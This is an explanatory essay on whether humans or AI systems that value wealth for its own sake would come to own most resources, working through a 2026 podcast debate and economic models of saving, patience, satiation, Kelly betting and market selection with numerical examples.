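# Would humans or AIs that value wealth for its own sake come to control most resources?

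## What is the claim, and what would it mean to dominate?

Most people want wealth for what it buys, such as a house, a safer old age or an inheritance for their children. Some people, and perhaps some future AI systems, may want wealth for its own sake and keep accumulating it after they run out of things to spend it on. Because such agents spend so little, their fortunes grow faster than everyone else's. According to a selection argument, they will therefore eventually own nearly everything, however few of them there were at the start, and their wants will determine what the economy produces. If some of them are AI systems, the argument bears on how humans and AIs would divide the world's resources.

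The argument came up in June 2026, when the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the economists Philip Trammell and Alex Imas. Trammell heads economics at Epoch, a research organisation that studies AI. Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago. They were discussing whether people would still earn wages once machines can make almost anything. Imas thought people might, since customers will pay extra for a human doctor or barista. Patel pointed out that only humans have that taste, and asked what would happen once other kinds of agents were doing much of the spending.

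Patel's own answer was an analogy with biology. Evolution favoured creatures with certain drives, and those drives now determine what a hundred-trillion-dollar world economy produces. He expects something similar to happen to AIs, or to firms with AIs inside them. Things that grow become common, and the agent that grows fastest is probably one that saves heavily and always wants more of some resource, such as computing power. He argued that a couple of such agents would be enough for their preferences to dominate the whole economy, because their share would outgrow the rest.

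Trammell agreed in the case of people who do not satiate in capital, meaning they always find another machine or power plant worth having. He imagined someone who wants to explore the universe or vastly enlarge their own mind. If that person is rational, they save more than someone who has enough, and in the long run they own most of the wealth.

Imas agreed that the conclusion holds for anyone who truly wants accumulation itself. But he said "that's just not how preferences usually work", because people who have enough material comfort turn to social standing. On his account, the typical tycoon accumulates wealth to be admired, and then buys things.

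The three disagree less than they seem to. Imas was describing the typical person, while Patel's argument needs only a few exceptions. Imas said he had nothing to add on whether a few exceptions could be enough, and Trammell replied that such exceptions are visible both in history and today. The appeal to ordinary human psychology also doesn't apply to AIs. Imas said he would have no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI with its own welfare to prefer dealing with humans.

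### Saving, growth and having enough

A person saves the income they do not consume. If they invest it, it earns a return (r), measured as a percentage of the amount invested per year. Suppose that two sisters each inherit $100,000 and invest it at a return of 5%, while living mainly on their wages. The elder spends a fiftieth of each year's return and reinvests the rest, so her fortune grows by 4.9% a year. The younger spends four-fifths of her return, so her fortune grows by 1% a year. After fifty years the elder has about $1.09 million and the younger about $164,000. The gap is so wide because returns compound, which means that the sisters earn returns on the past returns they reinvested as well as on the original $100,000.

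One reason the elder sister is thrifty might be that she is patient. Economists measure patience with a discount rate (ρ), which is how much less a person values a benefit for each year it is delayed. Someone with a discount rate of 3% values a holiday a year from now about 3% less than the same holiday now. A patient person has a low discount rate and needs a smaller reward for waiting.

Another reason might be that she is slower to reach satiation, the state in which more of a good adds almost nothing to a person's welfare. Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* that about 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today. Output boomed, but people can eat only so much, so food took a smaller share of their income as they grew richer. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, Trammell applies the same idea to almost everything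 sold in shops. He argues that if everyone had warehouses of luxury cars, clothes and fresh food, anyone who likes concerts even slightly would prefer one concert ticket to another doubling of those goods.

He also gives a formula in which the benefit from K units of machine-made goods is 10(1 − e^(−K)), which approaches a ceiling of 10 as K grows. The first unit adds about 6.3, but going from five units to ten adds less than 0.07. A person with these tastes therefore has little reason to save for a sixth unit, while someone whose benefit rises in proportion to K always has the same reason to want one more.

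An economy's labour share is the fraction of its income that goes to workers, and its capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and power, and $60 goes to the bakers and $40 to the owners of the ovens and building, its labour share is 60% and its capital share is 40%. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay that set out much of the argument before the June conversation, put the historical capital share of developed countries at 20 to 40%.

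Full automation, as Trammell and Patel define it, requires that machines could feasibly make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Robots that can bake, for example, would have to be plentiful as well as feasible. People may still work in such an economy, perhaps for very high wages, but nobody needs human labour to produce the things people value. Whether an economy meets the definition depends partly on what people accept as a close substitute. Concert audiences pay partly to hear human beings play, and Trammell calls goods of this sort human-intrinsic. The economy would meet the definition if listeners came to treat a robot orchestra as near enough, but not if they spent more and more of their income on the human one as machine-made goods became plentiful.

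### Wealth as an end and as a means

An accumulator is an agent, human or AI, that reinvests nearly all its returns, for whatever reason. An intrinsic accumulator does so because it values wealth for its own sake. An instrumental accumulator wants the wealth for some later purpose.

An imaginary offer shows the difference between wanting wealth as a means and wanting it for its own sake. Suppose a woman has spent forty years building a fortune to eradicate malaria, and someone offers to eradicate it tomorrow in exchange for all her money. She would accept. An intrinsic accumulator with the same fortune and the same forty years of thrift would refuse any such bargain, because they value the wealth itself. Before the offer, an outsider could not tell the two people apart by looking at their accounts.

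A person can also move from one group to the other. John Stuart Mill described how in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of his *Utilitarianism*. At first, money is no more desirable than a "heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it will buy. Then they come to associate money with those things so strongly that they desire it for itself.

In the June conversation Trammell named two purposes that could make an instrumental accumulator want wealth nearly as much as an intrinsic one. People who want political, philosophical or religious influence can end up in an arms race, where each side needs more because the other has more. Total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the sum of welfare in it, could always use more capital to create additional happy beings. Patel thought it made no difference what the optimiser was greedy for. That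 is reasonable when considering who ends up with the wealth, but the purpose matters more to what happens to the wealth afterwards, since the malaria campaigner means to spend hers.

The desire for status is hard to classify. Imas thinks human wants include an unlimited desire to stand above other people, which he traces through Augustine, Hobbes and Rousseau. In his experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, picked at random, could not have it. This is one reason he expects rich people to spend on rare and human-made things. But people can also compete over who owns the most, and Trammell suggests, in work published by Forethought, that the purest form of such competition is over places on the wealth leaderboard. Strictly speaking, someone competing this way wants rank and wants wealth as the way to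 get it, but they will behave very much like a person who wants wealth for itself, at least while a rival is close behind.

### Three senses of "dominate"

The claim that accumulators would dominate the economy could mean that they would own most of the wealth, decide what the economy produces, or consume most of what it produces. Writers on the subject readily switch between these meanings, but an agent can do one of these things without the others.

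Ownership, the simplest to define, covers shares, land, machines and any other claim that a person can sell or draw income from. People decide what the economy produces through their spending, including investment. Patel used Mark Zuckerberg to illustrate the difference. Zuckerberg buys some very human services, such as martial arts coaching, but most of his wealth is Meta stock. As controlling shareholder, he could have the company pay out its wealth as dividends and spend them on himself. He prefers to have it build more data centres, so the orders go to makers of chips and cooling equipment.

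In the extreme case, one or two people could be enough to have this kind of influence. In the essay for Forethought, Trammell argues that once machines can build machines without human help, a single person who accumulates capital on a large scale and always wants more could in principle drive the capital share of the economy to 1. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of machines, and almost none to workers. Two people competing to have the larger capital stock could have the same effect.

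A group's influence can still differ from its share of wealth. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) modelled a financial market and found that irrational traders can move asset prices substantially even after their share of wealth has become negligible. In related work, Kogan and colleagues found that irrational traders may also survive without affecting prices. Prices help to steer investment, so who owns what is an imperfect guide to who shapes production.

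The difference between consumption and ownership is clearer, as the two sisters show. After fifty years the elder owns 87% of their combined fortune, but she spends only about $1,100 a year while the younger spends about $6,600. The younger therefore does 86% of the consuming with 13% of the wealth. But the elder spends a small, fixed fraction of a fortune that grows faster than her sister's. If they or their heirs keep the same habits, her spending will overtake her sister's after about 97 years, though it never would if she spent nothing.

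Real households show milder versions of the same mismatch. According to *Inequality in 3-D*, a conference paper on income, consumption and wealth, younger adults often consume more than they earn and have little or negative wealth, while older adults often have high wealth and consumption but low income.

The distinction matters for humans and AIs. Suppose an AI system owned nearly all the world's capital and reinvested all its returns in more data centres. Humans would then do all the consuming, but the total they consumed could still be small. How well they lived would depend on their wages and the income from their own small holdings.

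Official statistics might not show who dominated such a world. The June conversation covered von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material of each solar system they reach. Trammell observed that gross domestic product includes only final consumption goods and investment goods, so it is unclear how to count a probe that owned itself. He thought labour's share of income might still look high, "the way we usually count it", and Imas said that with AI beings everything depends on how people do the accounting.

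### What the claim needs

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi objected that Trammell and Patel's essay often leaves its assumptions implicit and that those assumptions are unlikely to hold. The assumptions he identified include high returns on capital and a world stable enough for wealth to pass to descendants. For accumulators in general, human or AI, the claim depends on a chain of five conditions.

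1. Such agents exist. At least a few people or AI systems want more wealth without limit, or act as if they did.
2. They keep saving. The habit has to last as long as the fortune does, which means that it has to outlive a change of heart and carry over to whoever controls the money next.
3. Returns hold up. The sisters' fortunes diverge only because capital earns something; at a return of zero, thrift would preserve the elder's money without multiplying it. Imas raised this point in June, suggesting that returns would fall if people became satiated with capital, and that the rich would then consume more.
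4. Fortunes survive. A dissipation shock is an event that breaks up a fortune, such as a spendthrift heir, a war, or a foundation that spends its endowment. Such shocks must be rare enough, or small enough, for compounding to outrun them.
5. Others respect the property. An accumulator has to keep what it owns in the face of taxes, theft, revolution and seizure by a state. An AI system faces an earlier hurdle as well, because it can accumulate on its own account only if the law, or whoever controls the system, lets it own anything at all.

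## Does whoever saves most end up owning most?

In the example of the two sisters, the elder's fortune grew by 4.9% a year and the younger's by 1%. Any two groups whose wealth grows at different steady rates will separate in the same way. Suppose group A starts with wealth A₀ and grows at rate a, while group B starts with B₀ and grows at rate b. If growth compounds continuously, then after t years

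A / B = (A₀ / B₀) × e^((a − b)t)

where e is about 2.718. The growth rates enter only through the gap between them. A group growing at 12% a year pulls away from one growing at 10% no faster than a group growing at 3% pulls away from one growing at 1%.

Suppose accumulators own 1% of all wealth, so everyone else owns 99 times as much. If accumulators' wealth grows at rate a and everyone else's at rate b, accumulators own half of all wealth after t years, when e^((a − b)t) reaches 99 and (a − b)t is about 4.6. That takes about 230 years if their wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and about 46 years if it grows 10 points faster. In either case, they own 99% after twice as long.

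Years until the faster-growing group owns half of all wealth:

| Starting share | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 919 | 230 | 46 |
| 0.01% | 1,842 | 461 | 92 |
| One millionth | 2,763 | 691 | 138 |

A group that starts with a millionth of the world's wealth has ten thousand times less than one that starts with 1%, but it takes only three times as long to end up owning most wealth. Patel's remark that a couple of agents would be enough rests on this arithmetic.

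Accumulators come to own most resources only if the gap lasts. If it starts at 2 percentage points and halves every 50 years, their share rises from 1% to about 4% and levels off there.

If an agent lives off its capital and reinvests a fraction s of its return r, its wealth grows at a rate of s × r. Suppose one group reinvests 90% of its returns and another reinvests 50%. When capital earns 5% a year, the first group's wealth grows 2 percentage points faster than the second's. When capital earns 25%, it grows 10 points faster. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. If they are right, differences in saving rates that once took centuries to matter could matter within a lifetime.

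People who earn wages can save from them too, which can change who ends up owning most. Michau, Ono and Schlegl (2023) recount a 1960s debate about this in *The Preference for Wealth and Inequality*. Luigi Pasinetti argued that in the long run only capitalists' saving determines how much capital an economy accumulates. Paul Samuelson and Franco Modigliani replied that if workers save enough of their income, they end up owning the entire capital stock.

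### The most patient household

So far we have taken saving rates as given. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, worked out what people would choose to save, given their discount rates. If the return on capital exceeds a person's discount rate, they save now and their consumption rises over time. If the return is lower, they consume more now, running down their capital and borrowing as much as lenders will allow, and their consumption then falls towards bare subsistence.

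At the end of the paper, Ramsey supposed that families live for ever and differ in their discount rates, and that some finite income gives a family the greatest utility it could have, which he called bliss. Once the interest rate has settled, every family with a discount rate below it must have reached bliss, since otherwise the family would still be increasing its spending. Every family with a higher discount rate must be at subsistence. Society would therefore divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

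Many families can belong to the thrifty class because each stops accumulating when it reaches bliss. Without that ceiling, the class shrinks to one household, or to several that are exactly equally patient. Michau and colleagues credit the formal proof to Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980).

Suppose three households have discount rates of 2%, 4% and 6%. They all earn wages but can't borrow against future ones. Capital earns 8% at first, so all three save. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less to output and the return falls. Once it drops below 6%, the least patient household starts to spend its capital. Below 4%, the second household does the same. The return settles at 2%, where the most patient household has no reason to add to its capital or spend it. That household then owns all the capital, and the other two live on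 their wages. According to Hayashi, an economist at the University of Glasgow, if the return never falls, households split into two groups, and the wealth of one goes to zero or subsistence while the wealth of the other grows without limit.

In the three-household example, the owner of the capital does not receive all the income. If the labour share is 60%, as in the bakery example, and all three households earn the same wages, the two without capital still receive 40% of the economy's income between them. They would be much poorer relative to the owner if the labour share fell close to zero. If the most patient household were an AI system and the others were human, humans would live on whatever income still went to labour.

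Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs, and the outcome is then far less extreme. Patient people save when they are young and spend all their savings before they die, while impatient people borrow when they are young and repay later. Each generation starts from nothing, so no group's fortune keeps growing. Wealth concentration depends on an owner that persists, such as a family that thinks like a single person, a trust, or an AI system that nobody switches off.

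Newcomers can also weaken the result. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* models an economy that new agents keep entering with no wealth. In some cases the most patient agents still end up with all the capital, but in others less patient agents hold some too. A growing population keeps capital scarcer and its return higher, so saving can still be worthwhile for a moderately patient newcomer. According to Michau and colleagues, permanent differences in patience lead to extreme inequality, but if a family's patience varies at random over time, a few very large fortunes emerge rather than a single owner.

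### How fast consumption loses its value

Two equally patient agents can still save very different amounts. Curvature (σ) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value: when consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about σ%. An agent has planned well when it can't gain by moving a dollar of spending from one year to another. A dollar saved for a year earns r, and waiting costs ρ, so the value of the last dollar spent has to fall by r − ρ each year. For that to happen, consumption has to grow at a rate of

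(r − ρ) / σ

Suppose that capital earns 10% a year and two agents both have a discount rate of 2%. If the first has a curvature of 1 and the second has a curvature of 2, the first's consumption grows at 8% a year and the second's at 4%. When all their income comes from capital, their wealth grows at the same rates, because the first spends 2% of its wealth each year and the second spends 6%.

If each starts with $1 million, the slow spender has about $3 billion after a century and the faster spender about $55 million, a ratio of about 55. At the start, the slow spender consumes a third as much as the faster spender. Its consumption catches up after about 27 years and is 18 times as high by the end of the century.

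An agent falls much further behind if the curvature of its utility rises as it gets richer. This happens with exponential utility, where the benefit approaches a ceiling, as in Trammell's formula 10(1 − e^(−K)). Each extra unit of consumption cuts the value of the next by the same percentage, so the agent raises its consumption by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. With the same return and discount rate, that amount is 0.08 units a year under Trammell's formula.

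If the agent starts by consuming 1 unit a year, it consumes 9 units a year after a century. To pay for this plan, it needs about 18 units of wealth at the start and about 98 units a century later. An agent that also starts with 18 units but has a curvature of 1 would have more than 53,000 by then. The agent with the ceiling would own less than 0.2% of their combined wealth, and its share would keep falling towards zero. More patience wouldn't stop the decline, because even with a discount rate of zero, its consumption would rise by 0.10 units a year instead of 0.08.

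A taste for human company or live performance doesn't by itself have this effect. In the June conversation with Patel, Trammell compared someone who prefers a human therapist with someone who is happy to talk to an AI. He argued that if the two have equal wealth and become satiated with capital equally quickly, they should value future capital, relative to capital today, about equally. They would then save similar amounts. Running out of uses for machines puts a person at a disadvantage, whatever else they enjoy.

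### Why the biggest gambler does not win

Saving decides how much an agent invests, but its wealth also depends on how it invests. Imagine a bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. A player can repeat the bet for ever and chooses what fraction f of their wealth to stake each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds about 60% of the bets win, so wealth typically grows at a rate of

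0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

per round, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is largest when f is 20%, where it comes to about 2%.

| Stake, as a share of wealth | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Typical (median) wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 times the start | 4.5 times the start |
| 20% | 51 times the start | 7.5 times the start |
| 40% | 2,200 times the start | 0.8 times the start |
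| 100% | 83 million times the start | nothing |

A player who wants to maximise expected wealth should stake everything every round, because each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. But a single loss ruins that player, and the chance of avoiding one for 100 rounds is less than one in a billion trillion. The player's average wealth is enormous only because of that tiny chance of an astronomical fortune. Samuelson and Steiner give a general version of this result in *Growth and Redistribution*, a set of teaching slides. They state that for bets in which only one asset pays out, maximising expected return leads to bankruptcy with probability 1 if play goes on for ever.

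The Kelly rule is to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which here means 20%. Kelly showed in 1956 that this gives the highest long-run growth, as Ziemba (2016) explains in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. The rule also maximises the median outcome, but Ziemba lists drawbacks, including extremely large bets when the odds look very favourable. Paul Samuelson objected that the rule isn't right for everyone, since a rational person may care a great deal about rare but extreme outcomes. That is a good objection to the rule as advice, but it doesn't affect the selection argument, which depends only on which fortunes usually grow fastest.

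Selection therefore favours an agent that always wants more but values each doubling of its wealth equally, rather than one that values every extra dollar equally and so maximises expected wealth. This considerably narrows Patel's idea of a greedy optimiser. An AI system that valued every extra unit of computing power equally would accept bets that an agent accumulating over the long run has to refuse.

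Reckless agents can still do very well for a while. Suppose a million players each stake everything they have on a separate bet every round, while another million, with the same starting wealth, follow the Kelly rule. After 20 rounds only about 37 of the reckless players are left, but they own about 95% of the two groups' combined wealth. By round 40 the chance that any of them has money left is about 1 in 750. Looking at who is richest at round 20 would therefore be a misleading way to judge who wins in the long run.

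Luck can outweigh skill for a long time, even under the Kelly rule. After 100 rounds of this bet, a player who follows the rule perfectly still has about an 18% chance of being poorer than at the start. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, nevertheless says the rule is close to the plan that would win an evolutionary competition. The post also reports that if stock prices depart from the values Kelly investors would put on shares, investors using some other strategy can enter with an arbitrarily small amount of money and gain market share.

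### What financial markets select for

Economists have studied a related process called market selection. The idea is that markets move wealth towards traders with accurate beliefs, so prices come to reflect their beliefs. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) illustrates this with traders who all spend the same fixed fraction of their wealth each period. They divide the rest between two securities according to how likely they think each is to pay out. The price of each security is then an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

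Suppose the first security pays out 60% of the time. Ana believes this, while Ben thinks the chance is 50%. Ana's wealth relative to Ben's rises by a fifth each time the security pays out and falls by a fifth each time it doesn't. On average she gains about 2% a period on him. These numbers match the betting example because the bet is the same. If Ben owns nearly everything, the market offers even odds on an event with a 60% chance. As Ana's share approaches 100%, the price approaches the true probability.

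Ben can still end up owning most of the wealth if he is patient enough. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, which is the logarithm of their discount factor minus a measure of how far their beliefs are from the truth. (A discount factor is the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now, so its logarithm is roughly minus the discount rate, or −ρ.) Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. If Ben has a discount rate of 1% and an error that costs him 2% a year, his index is −3%. If Ana's beliefs are perfect but her discount rate is 4%, hers is −4%. Her consumption therefore shrinks to almost nothing, and prices end up reflecting Ben's mistake. So owning most of the wealth is weak evidence of having the most accurate beliefs.

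The index leaves out attitudes to risk, which is surprising after the Kelly rule. *Evolution and market behavior* (Blume and Easley, 1992) assumes fixed saving rates, and under that assumption wealth grows fastest for the investors whose tastes are closest to logarithmic. Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) instead let traders choose how much to save. In an economy whose total resources stay within fixed limits, a cautious trader then makes up for a slow-growing portfolio by saving more. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives whenever resources are allocated so that nobody can gain without someone else losing.

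Blume and Easley assume that resources are limited, and they say that their conclusions may fail if total resources grow too quickly. This matters a great deal here because AI might cause the economy to grow rapidly. Curvature, also called relative risk aversion, matters again in Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), where survival depends on the combination of accurate beliefs, patience and curvature.

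Which agent wins depends on how fast the economy grows. An agent's consumption grows at (r − ρ)/σ, where r is the return, ρ is its discount rate and σ is its curvature. To keep up with an economy growing at g, it needs a return of at least ρ + σg, and the agent that can manage with the lowest return survives. Compare a patient agent that satiates quickly (ρ = 1%, σ = 3) with an impatient one that satiates slowly (ρ = 4%, σ = 1). When the economy grows at 1%, the patient agent needs a return of 4% and the impatient one needs 5%, so the patient agent wins. When the economy grows at 5%, the patient agent needs 16% and the impatient one only 9%, so the impatient agent wins. Rapid growth therefore favours agents that are slow to satiate over agents that are merely patient. In this example, the changeover comes at a growth rate of 1.5%.

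These results also assume complete markets, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible event. Real people can't insure fully against losing a job or having a business fail. In Blume and Easley's analysis, wealth may then fail to shift toward people with more accurate beliefs. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices* cites numerical examples in which less informed agents survive and may even come to dominate. This can happen when people overestimate a danger they can't insure against, because they save more than the danger warrants and the extra saving can outweigh the mistake.

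Wealth can concentrate even when no one is more inclined to save than anyone else. In *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, Fernholz and Fernholz (2014) modelled households that live forever and are equally patient and able, but whose investments each carry their own risk. Without taxes or other redistribution, wealth still concentrated entirely at the top over time. Luck alone can therefore produce vast fortunes, so their existence doesn't show that heavy savers are coming to own most of the wealth.

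### Who would "inherit the earth"

Trammell and Patel apply these ideas to a world where capital can replace labour. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to grow more unequal over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. When the rich accumulated capital, interest rates therefore fell and wages rose. If robots can supply the hands, this check on inequality disappears.

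Trammell and Patel then imagine that after full automation everyone faces the same tax rate, avoids shocks to their wealth, saves the same fraction and earns the same return. Inequality would settle at a high level, which they illustrate with a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for income. This measure runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. The American figure is 0.42, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep saving a larger fraction and earning a higher return than average, in which case inequality would continue to rise.

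In Trammell and Patel's account, the earth would then belong to the people who

- start out richest;
- are most patient, or save a lot for some other reason;
- invest in the way closest to the Kelly rule;
- are most willing and able to commit themselves to saving and investing like this.

The table of waiting times suggests that starting wealth hardly matters, so it is odd to see it at the top. A fortune of $1 million would catch up with one of $1 billion in about 345 years if it grew 2 percentage points a year faster. Starting wealth matters permanently only if growth rates are equal or if larger fortunes earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel expect large investors to have an advantage, partly because the fastest-growing companies are often private and closed to small savers. The share of American corporate capital held by private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel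 acknowledge that AI could narrow the gap between large and small investors, for example by making it easier to pool small savings.

Higher returns can matter more than a higher saving rate. Suppose a billionaire earns a 7% return and spends 40% of it, while a small saver earns 4% and spends nothing. The billionaire's wealth grows at 4.2% a year and the saver's at 4%, so the saver falls further behind despite saving a larger share of their income.

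The second item covers anyone who saves heavily for any reason, including a miser or an heir who isn't allowed to spend the money in his family trust. Someone who wants wealth for its own sake has a reason to save even when their discount rate is high.

The claim about the Kelly rule assumes that everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities, and that at least some people invest in roughly the Kelly way. Under those assumptions, the probability that these people together own at least 99% of the world approaches 1 over time, and the same is true of any other share below 100%. Trammell and Patel expect talent for picking investments to stop mattering once AIs do the investing, since everyone with the same budget could buy equally good advice. Investors would still differ in their appetite for risk. Trammell and Patel advise people who aren't already among the richest to take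 unusually large risks, although "you will probably go bust", because nothing else gives them a chance of catching up. Most people who followed that advice would drop out early.

Committing to keep saving may be the hardest condition to meet. Accumulators who start with 1% of all wealth and outgrow everyone else by 2 points a year need 230 years to reach half, and they could lose the whole gain if they or their heirs spent 99% of the fortune. Today an heir who squanders an inheritance can still work, but Trammell and Patel argue that in an automated economy a family could essentially never recover. They therefore expect more people to use trusts that stop descendants from spending quickly, and a growing share of income to go to charitable foundations that commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but that would barely slow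 a foundation whose investments earned several times as much. AI agents may have an advantage over heirs and trustees, because it may be much easier to get them to commit to a policy and keep to it.

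## How does wanting wealth for its own sake change what an agent does?

Families put money into trusts because some heir will eventually want to spend it. An agent that values wealth for its own sake doesn't need a trust to restrain it, because it already wants to keep the wealth.

Weber (1905), in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, called the pursuit of wealth for its own sake the "spirit of capitalism". In 1919 John Maynard Keynes described the same attitude among the European rich before the First World War. In theory they saved for old age or for their children, but in practice, he wrote, their savings were "never to be consumed, neither by you nor by your children after you". He thought Europe could never have built up so much fixed capital if it had divided its wealth equally.

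Economists describe a person's wants with a utility function, a formula that turns the person's consumption into a number representing their welfare. In 1968 Mordecai Kurz added wealth to the formula. According to Rehme (2011), in *'Love of Wealth' and Economic Growth*, Kurz found that an economy could then follow many complicated paths, but he gave little economic intuition for them. Heng-fu Zou in 1994 and Christopher Carroll in 2000 connected the formula to Weber's idea. Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, notes that other economists treat it as shorthand for the status that wealth brings, so the formula covers people who compete to be wealthier than others as well as misers.

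### The simplest case

Suppose an agent lives off its capital for ever and earns a return of r. Each year it gets utility of

ln(consumption) + γ × ln(wealth)

where γ is the strength of its preference for wealth. It discounts future utility at a rate of ρ. If it spends a fraction m of its wealth each year, its wealth grows at r − m. Apart from terms that don't depend on m, its total discounted utility is

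ln(m) / ρ − (1 + γ) × m / ρ²

The first term is the benefit of consuming more out of any given fortune. The second is the cost of having a smaller fortune later. An ordinary saver bears that cost only as lower consumption in future. An agent that loves wealth also minds the smaller fortune itself, so the cost is 1 + γ times as large. The total is highest when

m = ρ / (1 + γ)

No plan that varies the fraction of wealth consumed does better. Rehme derives a formula that also includes wages. In a steady state, a person with wages w and capital k consumes (w + ρk) / (1 + γ), which is the same rule when wages are zero.

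An agent with a discount rate of 3% and no love of wealth spends 3% of its wealth each year. An agent with the same discount rate that loves wealth, with γ = 2, spends 1%. If capital earns 5%, the wealth-lover's wealth grows at 4% a year and the ordinary saver's at 2%. If both start with $1 million, after a century the wealth-lover has about $55 million and the ordinary saver has $7.4 million. The wealth-lover at first consumes $10,000 a year, compared with the ordinary saver's $30,000, but its consumption catches up after 55 years.

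An agent with a discount rate of 1% and no love of wealth would also spend 1% a year. It would make the same choices as the agent that loves wealth, even if returns were unpredictable. Both would also take the same risks, because both do best by following the Kelly rule. You couldn't tell them apart from records of their saving and investing, and the same would be true of two AI systems managing their own funds.

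The patient agent and the agent that loves wealth would begin to behave differently if both learned that they would lose everything in ten years. The patient agent would immediately start spending at a rate of about 10.5% of its wealth a year, because it values money only for what it can consume. The agent that loves wealth would start at about 3.9%. It would also spend everything by the end, but it would leave more of the spending until the last few years.

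The return doesn't appear in the formula for m, so Imas's point that the rich would consume more if returns fell doesn't apply to this agent. It would spend 1% of its wealth a year whether capital earned 30% or 2%, although its fortune would shrink at any return below 1%. The fraction is constant because utility is logarithmic. With other curvatures, the fraction would rise or fall somewhat as the return changed.

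An agent that values wealth for its own sake behaves as if its capital earned a higher return than it does. In the example, owning one more dollar for a year gives the agent as much satisfaction as 2 cents of extra consumption, so it acts as if capital earned 7% instead of 5%.

### When wealth is a luxury

In the simplest case, the extra return is 2 percentage points for rich and poor alike. Michau and colleagues instead assume that wealth is a luxury good, meaning that people want more of it relative to other things as they get richer. In their model, when wealth rises by 1%, the value of another dollar of it falls by about μ%. The corresponding figure for consumption in their main calculations is 1%, so wealth is a luxury whenever μ is below 1.

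One estimate of μ, chosen to fit American data, is 0.23. With that estimate, doubling a large fortune lowers the value of owning another dollar by only about 15%, while doubling a person's consumption halves the value of spending another dollar.

Michau and colleagues begin by assuming a fixed return on capital. This example uses their equations with simpler numbers. Capital earns 5%, the population grows by 1% a year and productivity by 2%, so the economy grows at 3%. Every household has a discount rate of 4%, a wage of $50,000 and a μ of 0.5. All amounts are relative to the growing economy, so a household whose wealth "holds steady" is keeping pace with everyone else.

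A household that doesn't value wealth for its own sake would need a 6% return to keep pace: 4% to make up for its impatience and 2% to make it willing to let consumption rise with productivity. Capital returns only 5%, so a household will keep pace only if the satisfaction of owning wealth makes up for the missing percentage point.

| Wealth | Extra return from owning it | What the household does |
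|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.9 points | Saves until it has $200,000 |
| $200,000 | 1.0 points | Holds steady |
| $5 million | 0.6 points | Runs its wealth down towards $200,000 |
| $31 million | 1.0 points | Holds steady, but only just |
| $125 million | 1.9 points | Outgrows the economy indefinitely |

A household with $50,000 has so little wealth that it is willing to give up some spending to have more. A household with $5 million feels less need for more wealth and still enjoys spending. A household with $125 million gains very little from spending another dollar but still wants to own more.

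The threshold is $31 million. If two households have identical tastes but one starts with $30 million and the other with $33 million, the first household's wealth falls to $200,000 while the second's grows without limit. When two groups grew at different steady rates, starting wealth affected only how long the faster-growing group took to get ahead, but here it determines which household ends up richer. Michau and colleagues point out that differences in patience don't have this effect, since a patient household saves heavily whether it is rich or poor.

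A threshold exists only under certain conditions. If wages are high enough, every household accumulates without limit. If capital earns less than the economy's growth rate, households with equal wages all converge on the same wealth. A large fortune then shrinks relative to the economy even if its owner reinvests the entire return, and wages are too small to make up the difference. Piketty argued that inequality rises when the return on capital exceeds growth and falls otherwise, and Michau and colleagues wanted to explain the motive behind that pattern.

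The model's equations imply that when a household is so rich that wages are a negligible part of its income, its consumption rises by only about μ% for each 1% rise in its wealth. With μ at 0.23, such a household would consume only 1.7 times as much if its wealth grew tenfold.

### When returns can fall

Michau and colleagues then let the return depend on how much capital the economy has. Production needs both capital and labour, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. Over time the economy can settle in one of two ways.

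In the egalitarian steady state every household owns the same amount. In the inegalitarian one, a shrinking fraction of households own ever larger fortunes while everyone else settles at a low level of wealth. The outcome depends on what capital would earn if everyone owned an equal amount:

- If that return is below the economy's growth rate, the economy becomes egalitarian.
- If it is slightly above, either outcome is possible, and an economy that already has some very large fortunes becomes inegalitarian.
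- If it is far above, the economy becomes inegalitarian wherever it starts.

As the economy moves towards the inegalitarian state, the rich keep adding capital and the return on it falls towards the growth rate. Capital approaches the golden rule level, which allows the highest consumption an economy can sustain.

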